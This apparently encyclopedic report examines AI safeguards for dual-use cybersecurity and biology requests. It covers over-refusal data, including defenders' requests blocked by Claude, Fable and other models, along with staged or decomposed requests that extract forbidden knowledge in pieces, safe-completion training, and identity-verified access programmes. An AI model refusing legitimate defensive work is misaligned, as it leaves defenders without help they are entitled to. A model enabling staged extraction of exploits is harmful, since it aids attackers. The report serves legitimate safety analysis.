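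The proof shows less than the phrase "inevitable trade-off" might suggest. It sets an upper limit on usefulness but doesn't estimate how much usefulness a real product would lose. The guarantee in question must also hold against the worst possible user. A developer who only wants to make misuse slower or more expensive can accept some leakage, though the proof doesn't determine how much. The safeguards in the proof don't depend on who is asking, so a developer that verifies its users could set a different limit for each group. Nobody knows how to calculate what every possible answer would do to the beliefs of every possible attacker. Information censorship is better understood as a standard for evaluating safeguards than as a design for one.

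In the test, unlearning cut the model's accuracy on the full set of hazard questions from 66.0% to 37.5%. It also lowered the model's score on a broad test of academic knowledge from 82.4% to 76.0%, and it gave little protection against decomposition. The researchers had not tuned the procedure for this model, so a more careful attempt might preserve more general knowledge and give better protection.

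### Who decides what counts as forbidden

The definition of leakage depends on a list of forbidden answers, which someone has to write because the formula doesn't supply it. In the 2023 paper, the model's provider sets the rules, and Glukhov and colleagues call for definitions of what is impermissible that depend on the context. Providers also change their rules. Because Anthropic opened source-code searches to everyone in September 2026, the same list of flaws, given to the same user, could have counted as leakage in July and as permitted output in September.

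In the 2025 test, two small classifiers made the decision. The paper acknowledges that experts had not considered the WMDP questions explicitly dangerous. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. They also removed sensitive and export-controlled material, because publishing dangerous questions and answers would help attackers. The remaining questions cover knowledge that leads up to dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it, or is a component of it.

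Leading models of the period rarely refused these questions either. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) reports that two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP without refusing. If that figure covers the whole set, the two models refused at most a handful of the 744 questions that Glukhov and colleagues selected. Glukhov and colleagues' test does show that blocking a question's original wording fails to keep the answer from a persistent user. It is much weaker evidence that models refuse dangerous tasks and then supply the parts, because a well-guarded model would have answered most of the original questions when asked directly.

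A better list would not remove the problem for dual-use work. Li and colleagues recognise this in their discussion of unlearning, where they warn that removing dual-use knowledge, especially in cybersecurity, may hurt defenders as much as attackers, and suggest giving approved users an unrestricted model. An outcome standard can show that a user learned where a flaw is, but whether that is bad depends on facts about the user that the standard doesn't include.

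### Whether a better score means a real ability

Carrying out an attack takes more than recognising the right option in a list. Li and colleagues write that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but that one with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the necessary sequence of steps. Developers who still use the WMDP questions add similar warnings. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, notes that differences in chemistry scores do not directly establish differences in the practical capability for misuse.

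A more specific weakness of the questions is that a model can often guess the answer without knowing the subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always picking the longest option gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. They also showed three models only the answer options, and all three chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 items, or about 32%.

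This problem affects Glukhov and colleagues' result less than it would a single score. Their small model had the same answer options before and after it queried the large one, so it could use any such shortcut both times, and the comparison removes much of the effect. But the options may also have helped the small model choose what to ask and find the right answer by ruling out wrong ones. A real attacker has no such list, so some of the measured gain may come from the format of the test.

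Brown and colleagues, who also think that evaluators should measure what an attacker gains, raise a further doubt about WMDP. Across ten models, they found a correlation of only 0.11 between WMDP biology scores and general ability in biology, compared with 0.94 for their own, harder questions. They had an interest in showing that their questions were better, and they kept only 50 on biology, but the low correlation for WMDP suggests that it no longer separates strong models from weak ones.

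In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four openly available models answered between 78% and 86% of the biology questions correctly. The large Llama model that Glukhov and colleagues used as a source of expertise scored 82% before unlearning. An attacker who can run one of the newer models privately would have little reason to extract these answers from a guarded one.

In software security, the gap between knowing and doing is easier to check, because a tester can run the code. A maintainer who knows where a flaw is may have done most of the work of fixing it, while an attacker with the same knowledge may still have to write an exploit. The 2025 paper's measure of leakage would give both users the same score. It also uses the small model's unaided knowledge as its baseline, whereas practical uplift depends on everything else the user could have consulted, including search engines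 and unguarded models.

Brown and colleagues kept the principle but tried to fix the test. They had a model rewrite WMDP questions to be more harmful, then kept only those that safety-trained models refused, weaker models usually got wrong, and several strong models with fewer safeguards answered the same way. About 1% of the candidates met these criteria. Nobody independently verified the answers, so agreement among the strong models was used as a proxy for correctness.

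## The view that these are ordinary defensive requests

A maintainer who receives a repair, an explanation of the flaw and a test of the patch has what the job requires. Katie Moussouris, the security expert who read Amazon's report on Fable 5, thinks a model that supplies all three is doing what it should, regardless of what it refused to do just before. She told The Atlantic that the report showed "the model working as intended" (quoted in Willison, 2026). She also said that Anthropic, which had asked for her assessment, was not paying her.

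### Moussouris's argument

In an argument published on 14 June 2026, Moussouris concludes that blocking such requests hurts defenders and does little to stop attackers. Her conclusion depends on all three steps of the argument.

She first claims that the requests were defensive. Security teams repeatedly find a flaw, fix it and test the fix, and Luta Security's post calls running this loop the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defence. The explanation of the flaw lets a team decide whether the repair is urgent enough to interrupt other work. The test should fail on the old code and pass on the new; otherwise nobody knows whether the patch removed the cause or only a symptom. A careful maintainer would hesitate to accept a repair without either.

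Next, she argues that a developer can't remove the ability to find flaws without making the model worse at repair. A model trained to overlook flaws would leave them in the code it was asked to repair, and would probably write more of them into new code. Her argument is convincing about training but less so about safety classifiers, which leave the ability in place and block some requests to use it. When Anthropic's new classifier blocked a repair, the user got the repair from the weaker Opus 4.8. But the classifier still has to distinguish an ordinary repair request from one made to learn where the flaws are, and the two can have identical wording and code.

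Her last step is that attackers can use comparable models. Some are *open-weight*, meaning the developer publishes the model's parameters and anyone can run it without a provider's safeguards. US export controls don't cover the foreign ones, and Moussouris expected many of them to match Fable and Mythos within months. The argument depends most on this step, because an attacker can also ask a model to fix code. Blocking that request achieves little if the attacker can get the same answer elsewhere, but an ordinary request can still give an attacker something new if Fable finds flaws that no other available model can.

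More than 100 security professionals made much the same case in an open letter, also dated 14 June, to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, led the effort. According to SC Media, the signatories asked the government to lift the order and described Mythos-class models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They argued that the technique only made secure code review possible, which they do not consider an offensive capability.

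Stamos was more specific about Fable's limits in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). He said that a user can't give Fable the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask for all its security bugs, and that only Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview could turn proofs of concept into fully autonomous attacks. But Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so the second limit must come from Fable's safeguards. His reassurance about repairs therefore assumes that the safeguards hold at later stages, even though the letter called them a "source of humor" among security professionals on launch day.

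### The Wassenaar comparison

Moussouris compares the June order to an earlier attempt to control hacking tools, which she helped renegotiate. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states, 41 of them at the time, that coordinates export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. It can't bind its members, so each writes the controls into its own law. According to *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018), Britain and France negotiated the addition of "intrusion software" to the controls in 2013. The Arab Spring had revealed that repressive governments were using Western surveillance products to spy on dissidents.

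The definition covers software specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat protective measures. The software must also either extract data or change how a program runs so that the program carries out instructions from outside. The controls applied to the systems that command or deliver this software and to the technology for developing it, but not to the software itself. The control on technology caused much of the trouble, because it could cover the proofs of concept that researchers write to show that a flaw is real.

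The Commerce Department proposed a US version in May 2015 and received almost 300 comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) summarises the main objections: the wording was broader than intended, licensing would burden legitimate business, and the control on development technology could cripple research. The United States sought to renegotiate, failing in 2016 and succeeding in December 2017, with Moussouris as one of two outside technical experts. The members narrowed the software control to tools for "command and control" of intrusion software and excluded products that only provide basic updates. They also exempted technology shared for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. The revised US rule took effect in March 2022.

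The comparison holds in an important respect, because both times a government restricted something that attackers and defenders share, and the burden fell on the people who obey export law. Hinck notes that under the 2015 proposal, giving an exploit to a foreign national could have required a licence even inside the United States, much as the June order cut off Anthropic's foreign employees. The 2017 exemptions also show that governments can control hacking tools while protecting defensive work. The US definition of vulnerability disclosure, quoted in DLA Piper (2021), includes "identifying, reporting, or communicating a vulnerability", which covers much of the usual process of review and reporting.

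But the exemption protects an exchange of information between people, and someone who asks a model to fix a file may not intend to share the result with anyone. The US licence exception for other cybersecurity items, set out in eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, also depends on facts that a model usually can't check when it is asked to repair code. It excludes certain destinations and many foreign government users, and it does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against a system without its owner's authorization. The precedent supports exempting defenders, but it gives little support for treating a request as defensive because it reads that way.

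The history is also weaker evidence of harm than it may seem. The United States paused its version of the controls before it took effect. Moussouris wrote in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity* that every other member had already put the controls into national law. If the controls delayed defence, those countries should have produced some examples, but she described only hypothetical delays, such as export paperwork holding up the response to the WannaCry worm for days or weeks.

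The comparison is a stronger argument against the June order than against Anthropic's safeguards. The Wassenaar rules went through public comment and years of negotiation, whereas Lutnick imposed the order by letter. In an 18 June letter to Lutnick, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) called the order "a significant new application of export control authorities" to advanced AI. A safety classifier is a company's own product decision, so Anthropic can change one without asking 41 governments, and it loosened Fable's within three months.

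### What refusals cost defenders

The most detailed measurement comes from *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study from Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI models. The researchers collected 2,390 single-request conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. They measured the refusal rates of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's openly available Llama 3.3. Because the competition was authorized and the students were defending, they counted every refusal as a mistake.

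| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet / GPT-4o / Llama 3.3 | 19.5% / 10.2% / 6.6% |
| With / without attack-related terms | 30.5% / 11.2% |
| With / without a statement of authorization | 21.8% / 11.6% |
| With attack-related terms, and with / without a statement of authorization | 50.0% / 28.7% |
| System hardening (making a system's settings more secure) | 43.8% |
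| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models refused most often on some of the tasks that matter most during an attack. They also refused more often when students said they were authorized. Campbell and colleagues suggest that such a statement may mark a request as sensitive, or may resemble the false claims that attackers make. Individual words explain only part of the pattern. The researchers trained a program to predict refusals from the overall meaning of each request, and it scored 0.827 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A program that used only the presence of attack-related terms or a statement of authorization scored 0.572.

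The exact refusal rates are less certain than the pattern. The researchers detected refusals by searching for set phrases. This method counted 50% of a 200-response sample as refusals, but when three of the researchers checked the same responses by hand, they counted 35% by majority vote. If the method overcounted by the same proportion across the full set, the overall refusal rate would be about 8.5% instead of 12.2%. This correction is rough because refusals were far more common in the sample than in the full set.

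The finding about authorization is also less certain than it looks, since students may have mentioned their authorization mainly when asking for something risky. To test this, the researchers removed the statements of authorization from refused requests and sent the requests again, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But they don't report resending the same requests unchanged, and a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time, so some of the fall may be chance.

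The competition was defensive, but some of the requests were less clearly so. In one of the paper's examples, the user wanted a tool that would try default passwords on every web application in a network, which would count as high-risk dual use under Anthropic's July categories. A developer might reasonably want a model to decline that request without proof of who is asking. The study also doesn't show how much the refusals hurt. The researchers planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its score, but the paper gives no result.

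All three models date from 2024, and the study measured refusals by the models themselves, whereas many of the blocks on Fable come from separate classifiers. An incident in July 2026 suggests that the problem persists. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, was investigating an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent and had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that commercial models blocked the work because the log contained real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies those models as Claude Opus and Fable, and the intruders as OpenAI models.

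Anthropic's July categories list both log analysis and incident response as benign, so a block on this work was a false block by the company's own standard. Scale's students had no refusals in log analysis, but the researchers attribute this to how little those requests resembled attacks, whereas Hugging Face's log consisted largely of an attack.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it ran on its own machines, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. That limits what the case shows about how much the blocks harm defenders, since the company doesn't say how much time it lost to them. It also had the hardware and staff to switch models during an emergency, which a small hospital or water company might not. Hugging Face advises defenders to have such a model ready in advance, but says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures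 on hosted models."

Security companies have begun to plan around refusals. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that they are building products on several models at once and running open-weight models themselves. In *The safety penalty*, a post for Cisco's security research group, Bianco (2026) warns that restrictive models slow the response to live incidents. If defenders can switch models this easily, a refusal delays them, adds expense and perhaps lowers the quality of the help they get, but rarely leaves them with none. Attackers can switch too, as Moussouris points out.

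### The July follow-up

Moussouris returned to the subject on 2 July, the day after Fable 5 came back. Anthropic had admitted that the new classifier flagged more harmless coding and debugging. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argued that this confirmed her warning, because coding and debugging are the daily work of defence. She added that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos, and that those that most needed help would be left with the weaker model. She also claimed that every US developer was now under pressure to adopt oversensitive safeguards to avoid being singled out for export controls, but gave no examples.

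This time she compared the situation to the 1990s, when the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and companies shipped browsers with weak encryption that attackers could break. The parallel is loose, because weak encryption exposed everyone who used those browsers, whereas a blocked request to Fable goes to another capable model. She wants to abolish only the safeguards most likely to stop defenders or to add heavily to computing costs.

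Anthropic's later changes suggest that false blocks depend partly on tuning. Anthropic reduced cybersecurity blocks in Fable 5.1 and 5.2. It also retrained Fable's biology classifier on more detailed descriptions of harmless uses, and says the classifier now stops far fewer benign requests while still generally catching harmful ones. Moussouris is not alone in her continuing concern about access. An industry letter that OpenAI published in August called for responsible access to AI companies' models, especially for critical-infrastructure defenders with few resources.

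### From a repair to an exploit

Anthropic accepts much of this argument but still blocks automatic exploit generation, because attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a vulnerability report or a patch. A patch changes the faulty code, so it shows attackers where to look.

In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Anthropic researchers Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) turned off models' safeguards and measured how far the models could get when starting from recent security patches. The models first had to trigger the flaw that each patch fixed, which usually meant causing a crash, and then build a working exploit.

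| Task | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: trigger the flaw | 11 of 18 | 14 of 18 |
| Firefox: working exploit | 2 | 8 |
| Windows: trigger the flaw | 15 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Windows: exploit giving full control | 0 | 8 |

The Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each. Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour, while the median wait between a public fix and the release that delivered it to users was 19 days. These were small tests, and the Firefox ones used only the browser's JavaScript engine. A real attack also requires finding targets and avoiding detection.

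The results weaken the claim that a repair is harmless because it is a repair. Defenders need a test that triggers the flaw to check a patch, and in the Firefox experiment that test was also the starting point for the exploit. A private repair can be more sensitive than a published one. If a model finds an unreported flaw while fixing open-source code that other people run, the user who asked for the fix learns about the flaw before the maintainers do.

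They also support Moussouris's claim about comparable models most strongly for triggering flaws, where Opus 4.8 came fairly close to Mythos Preview. A weaker model could therefore have supplied most of what blocking the test would have withheld. Opus 4.8 fell far behind at building exploits, so blocking the exploit withheld a good deal that weaker models couldn't supply, at least until other models caught up.

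Xiao and colleagues want software companies to deliver patches faster and to remove whole classes of flaws, for instance by rewriting critical components in safer programming languages. Models that repair code well would help with both, and Xiao and colleagues don't recommend restricting repairs. Attackers can already study published patches, so if models refused to write new ones, attackers would still have the existing patches and some flaws would go unfixed.

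Moussouris asks for tests that confirm a patch works, and she doesn't ask for a model to write complete exploits in either of her posts. Such a test often only needs to cause a crash, so her position is compatible with a block on exploits if the classifier can detect when a test amounts to an exploit. This is hardest for flaws where a convincing test has to show that an attacker could take control.

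## The view that content or identity should decide, not apparent intent

Moussouris could call Amazon's requests defensive partly because she knew who had made them. A model usually has only the wording to judge by, and an attacker can word a request as a defender would. Some researchers would therefore have the safeguard judge the answer the model is about to give, or check who is asking, rather than guess the user's purpose.

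People who hold this view complain that refusals depend too much on phrasing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) opens with one question worded two ways. OpenAI's model o3 answered one version in full and refused the other. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports that three leading models did the same with two requests for identical actions. Fable 5 was similarly inconsistent when it declined to review code but agreed to fix it.

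### Rewarding the answer

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI developed *safe-completion training*, which the company used to train GPT-5 in 2025. It rewards the model for helping as much as it can without giving anything the developer's policy forbids. In ordinary refusal training, the developer instead labels each request safe or unsafe and rewards the model for complying with the safe ones and refusing the unsafe ones. A model trained this way learns when to refuse but little about what makes an answer dangerous.

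The model first learns from examples to choose among three kinds of response. It answers harmless questions in full. If a subject is restricted but not banned, it gives general guidance without operational detail. If it can't safely help even in part, it refuses, explains why and suggests alternatives. The model then practises, and two other models score each answer. One gives a safety score, s, from 0 for a severe breach of the policy to 1 for none. The other gives a helpfulness score, h, also from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

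reward = h × s

The scores below are made up, but they show how the formula works for a dual-use question.

| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operational detail | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Some detail, borderline breach | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| General explanation with safer alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

If the developer added the scores instead, the dangerous answer would get 1.0 and the bare refusal 1.1, so training would only slightly favor refusing. Multiplying them gives a seriously unsafe answer no reward, however helpful it is. The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as a well-explained refusal, so the model can still get some reward when it has to decline.

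OpenAI changed its policy on wrongdoing to fit this view. The test used to be whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and it is now whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. For example, a model may describe in broad terms how car thieves operate but may not provide a usable method.

Intent still matters in one case, when a user openly states a wish to do harm. The model should then refuse even information that the policy would otherwise allow. This exception is reasonable because people rarely gain anything by pretending to be attackers, whereas false claims of permission are easy to make and appear in records of real misuse.

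### Results on dual-use prompts

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair differed only in their safety training. The other pair was o3, which had refusal training, and GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training but differed from o3 in many other ways. Each model gave four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, and another model graded the answers.

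In the controlled pair, the new training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Its unsafe answers were also less harmful. On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

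Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, then compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

| Reviewers' judgement | Controlled pair: refusal / safe completion | o3 / GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is safe | 87% / 90% | 85% / 90% |
| Answer is the more helpful of the two | 30% / 53% | 32% / 56% |

The gain in helpfulness is much larger than the gain in safety, and reviewers still considered one answer in ten unsafe. The controlled model's helpfulness score rose by more than one point on malicious prompts, but much of that could come from refusing more informatively. On the automated grader's four-point scale, a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with some safety education scores 2.

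These are good results for single dual-use questions but weak evidence about staged requests. The reward applies to one answer at a time, so it teaches the model to keep each answer within the policy. A user could combine several permitted answers, which is the problem Glukhov and colleagues measured. Within one conversation, the model can see its earlier answers and might become more cautious, but Yuan and colleagues did not test for this.

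Software also leaves less room for a partial answer. A model can explain a flaw in general terms, but a test either triggers the flaw or it doesn't. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a compromise. When an ordinary user requests a demonstration of a published flaw, GPT-5.5 may decline to write the exploit and offer to check for affected versions or write detection rules. That is enough for a defender who wants to know which machines need the patch, but not for one who has to prove that the patch works.

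### What OpenAI has reported since

OpenAI says its later models are better at this, but gives fewer figures. According to its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at both safely completing unsafe requests and avoiding needless refusals. The improvement extends to severe cases where the danger comes from the broader context rather than an explicit request. Those cases are the closest to staged requests, but the overview doesn't specify how large the improvement is or whether any of the tests divided a task into steps.

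In cybersecurity, OpenAI has added safe completion but still relies heavily on refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the GPT-5.6 system card, Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that this can get in the way of harmless users, who can retry their prompts on a less capable model.

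The early models did worse in an outside test. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), which tests models that take images as well as text, found that the GPT-5 family had the highest average rate of safe completion, at only 7.9%. The smallest model, GPT-5-Nano, did best at 12.9%, but its behaviour was also the least stable when the researchers slightly altered the inputs. These results suggest that safe completion was much less reliable outside OpenAI's own tests, though a 2025 test with images is a poor guide to how current models handle code.

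### Irregular's five parameters

Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the security company Irregular, propose a way to write refusal policies for cybersecurity. Experts wrote prompts and rated them by their technical content, ignoring any stated purpose. They then looked for pairs of prompts that had the same ratings but seemed to deserve different treatment, and used these to revise the rating scheme. The final scheme has five parameters, each with four or five levels.

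| Parameter | What it measures | Lowest to highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out by complying | Almost none to nearly all |
| Offensive risk | How much harm the attack could do | Negligible to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer demonstrates | Non-expert to expert with over ten years' experience |
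| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve the user's security | Negligible to essential |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often defenders make such requests | Almost never to routinely |

Contribution and complexity together indicate how much the answer would improve an attacker's chance of success. Combined with risk, they give the request's value to attackers. Defensive benefit, frequency and complexity give its value to defenders. Complexity is included because a difficult answer can help a defender who lacks the skill to work it out.

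In their framework, Linder and colleagues assess the harm from a single answer but the benefit across all users, because a small share of attacks causes most of the damage, while defensive value builds up over many ordinary requests. They don't offer a formula or recommend a cut-off, but leave each developer to turn the ratings into a decision tree that suits its tolerance for risk.

One of the paper's defensive examples is a request to review an organisation's DNS configuration, the settings that connect its domain name to its servers and email, and suggest security improvements. The experts rated it as contributing almost nothing to an attack and offering significant defensive benefit. They also rated it as medium risk, fairly uncommon, and at the level of a practitioner with several years' experience. Two sample policies that use all five parameters allow the request. A third, which uses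 only risk and benefit, refuses it because the risk is not low. Linder and colleagues say this policy would certainly be too restrictive. The example shows why, since a system can be sensitive even when the requested work would only make it safer.

Another set of examples resembles the sequence of review, report and build. Scanning private code for common flaws contributes minimally to an attack. Writing exploits for the flaws found contributes meaningfully. If the model also finds targets and runs the exploits against them, it carries out nearly the whole attack. A policy could allow the scan and refuse to write the exploits without considering the user's motives.

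In the Amazon case, the review and the repair would probably get similar offensive ratings under the framework, since both reveal the flaws. The repair might get a higher rating for defensive benefit, since changing a system counts as well as detecting its weaknesses. A developer could therefore have a principled reason to allow the repair and refuse the review.

The ratings can distinguish requests that existing classifications of attack techniques group together. The paper compares two questions about making software start automatically, one for Windows and one for a type of Cisco network device. Three standard classifications put both in the same category. Irregular's experts rated the Windows question as low risk and common, since many ordinary programs start this way. They rated the Cisco question as medium risk, uncommon and technically harder.

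Linder and colleagues still give intent some weight. They treat a request that defenders seldom make as a weak sign of malice, although they note that many legitimate tasks are rare too. The ratings are also partly subjective. For example, experts disagreed about how much experience one data-extraction task required.

A larger gap is that people assigned all the ratings by hand. The paper leaves automatic rating to future work, so it reports no attack success rate or rate of false blocks. Wording could also sway a model trained to assign the ratings, which is the problem the framework is meant to solve.

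The framework also has a serious limitation for staged requests. It judges each prompt in isolation, so it can miss an attack split into requests that each contribute little. Its creators admit this and cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 as a real example. Even a system that knew which prompts came from the same person would miss the combined risk if it rated them one at a time. The creators call evaluation of single prompts "necessary but not sufficient" and want developers to add controls that consider several requests together. *Same Request, Different Outcome*, Irregular's summary of the paper, repeats the warning.

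The contribution parameter might extend to a whole conversation, because it already measures how much of an attack the user would still have to do. But someone would have to decide which attack a set of innocent-looking requests was leading to, and most such sets would not lead to one.

### Verified users

In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) argues that analyzing content cannot settle the hardest cases, because the same question can be harmless from one person and harmful from another. Whatever context a model infers from the chat comes from the user, who can invent it. Wybitul proposes relying on evidence that is harder to fake, such as an identity check, an institutional affiliation or a professional certificate.

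Under this proposal, experts would sort sensitive knowledge into categories and choose a form of verification for each. A classifier would check the model's output during generation. If the output fell into a category the user was not cleared for, the system would refuse and explain which verification was needed. If the classifier was unsure, the system might allow the answer but keep more detailed logs. In Wybitul's biology example, everyone can get basic knowledge, gene-editing protocols require an identity check, and questions about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. An identity check would cost less than $2 per user.

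The case for such a system is much stronger if the developer requires verification only for answers its model would otherwise refuse. Legitimate users then gain an option and lose nothing, and safety need not suffer as long as the checks deter nearly all attackers.

The developer could also require verification for answers that are now open to everyone. This would make decomposition harder because the attacker would need credentials to get the pieces, but so would every legitimate user. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for all questions about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries to Anthropic's Claude. The burden would fall unevenly, however, and a virologist might need verification for most of a day's work. The estimate also doesn't apply to software, where the pieces include reviewing and repairing code, which programmers do constantly.

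Wybitul acknowledges that some harmful knowledge may break down into parts that are all essential for harmless work. The paper is a high-level proposal without experiments, so the word "will" in its title is optimistic.

### Trusted access in practice

AI companies have since built programmes on a similar principle for security work. OpenAI announced its pilot in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) and now runs the programme under the name Daybreak. Anthropic divided its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers in October.

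| Level of access | Examples of the work it covers | Who can have it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, standard | Secure code review, patching | Everyone |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Approved individuals and organisations |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Penetration testing, exploit development | Approved organisations |
| Anthropic, standard | Code review, patching known flaws | Everyone |
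| Anthropic, Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws | Approved individuals and organisations |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Penetration testing, exploit development | Approved organisations, up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Approved organisations, up to 25 users |

An individual who applies to Anthropic needs a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. The company aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access requires more evidence. A testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers, public information about its services and proof of recent work. Organisations must also attest that they run background checks and control the devices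 their staff use. The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access.

Approval doesn't remove every restriction. Anthropic prohibits, at all levels, extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with stated malicious intent, and warns that its safeguards may still block permitted work. At OpenAI, members still get standard safeguards unless they turn Daybreak on. OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

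OpenAI's May 2026 post on GPT-5.5 shows how a user's level of access can determine how far a staged request gets. An ordinary user who asked for a demonstration of a published flaw was refused the exploit, while a verified defender received a working one. When the verified user asked the model to run it against a live system, it declined and suggested defensive checks. A more permissive model, available only with stronger verification, built a tool for attacking live systems and reported using it to break into a local test service. OpenAI chose these exchanges as illustrations, so they don't show how reliably the models keep to these limits.

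OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models complied at each level with requests for advanced work, such as chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of the requests under standard safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for Daybreak Red that OpenAI trained to refuse less, complied with 95.0%.

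Blue switched off the external safeguards on Sol, so the remaining refusals must have come almost entirely from the model's own training. The test covered work that Blue is not meant for, so it doesn't show that Blue is useless to defenders, but it does show how much Daybreak Red depends on identity. A model that complies with 95% of such requests provides little protection by itself, so most of the protection has to come from vetting and monitoring.

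In Wybitul's terms, both companies mostly use verification to restore access to work they would otherwise block, and they don't require it for common pieces such as code review. This spares ordinary programmers the check, but an unverified user can still collect those pieces. The safeguard must then detect the last, dangerous step from its content.

In *Cyber Safety*, written early in 2026 for users of its coding tool Codex, OpenAI said it wanted very few people to need its verification programme and planned to check individual requests in most cases instead of restricting whole accounts. By August, many defenders were facing high refusal rates across leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI said in September that Blue members would get access to Astra for advanced security work after an initial group of testers. In November,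 Astra still had standard safeguards for Blue members, and only Red members got fewer refusals.

### Privacy and exclusion

Verification connects a person's legal identity to a record of what they asked. Wybitul warns that this creates risks of surveillance and leaks. A security team's record may include unfixed flaws in its own products, which would be valuable to a thief.

A customer who doesn't want records kept may get less access. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* that OpenAI's more permissive models may come with limits on use without data retention, especially through third-party platforms. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control, which would reduce the risk of a leak from Anthropic. Individuals would not benefit if the option remains limited to organisations.

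Independent researchers also get less access. Individuals can't apply for exploit development at either company, though OpenAI has made a few exceptions. A lone bug hunter may therefore not get help building the exploit that shows how serious a flaw is. Individual members of Daybreak need a paid plan and a physical security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that they must also pass a government ID check.

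Identity checks can exclude legitimate defenders because of their location or clients, however careful they are. Anthropic considers the legal environment in which an organisation operates, including the risk that someone could compel it to share its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These are understandable concerns about where the capabilities might end up. Wybitul suggests manual approval for researchers in countries where the required certificates don't exist.

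Large, established organisations find it easiest to qualify for OpenAI's programme, judging by its early members. Those named in OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) are mostly large banks, technology companies and established security firms. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits to security work, and invited teams that protect open-source software and critical infrastructure to apply. Credits help small teams pay for models, but the teams still need approval to use the less restricted models.

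### Stolen credentials and insiders

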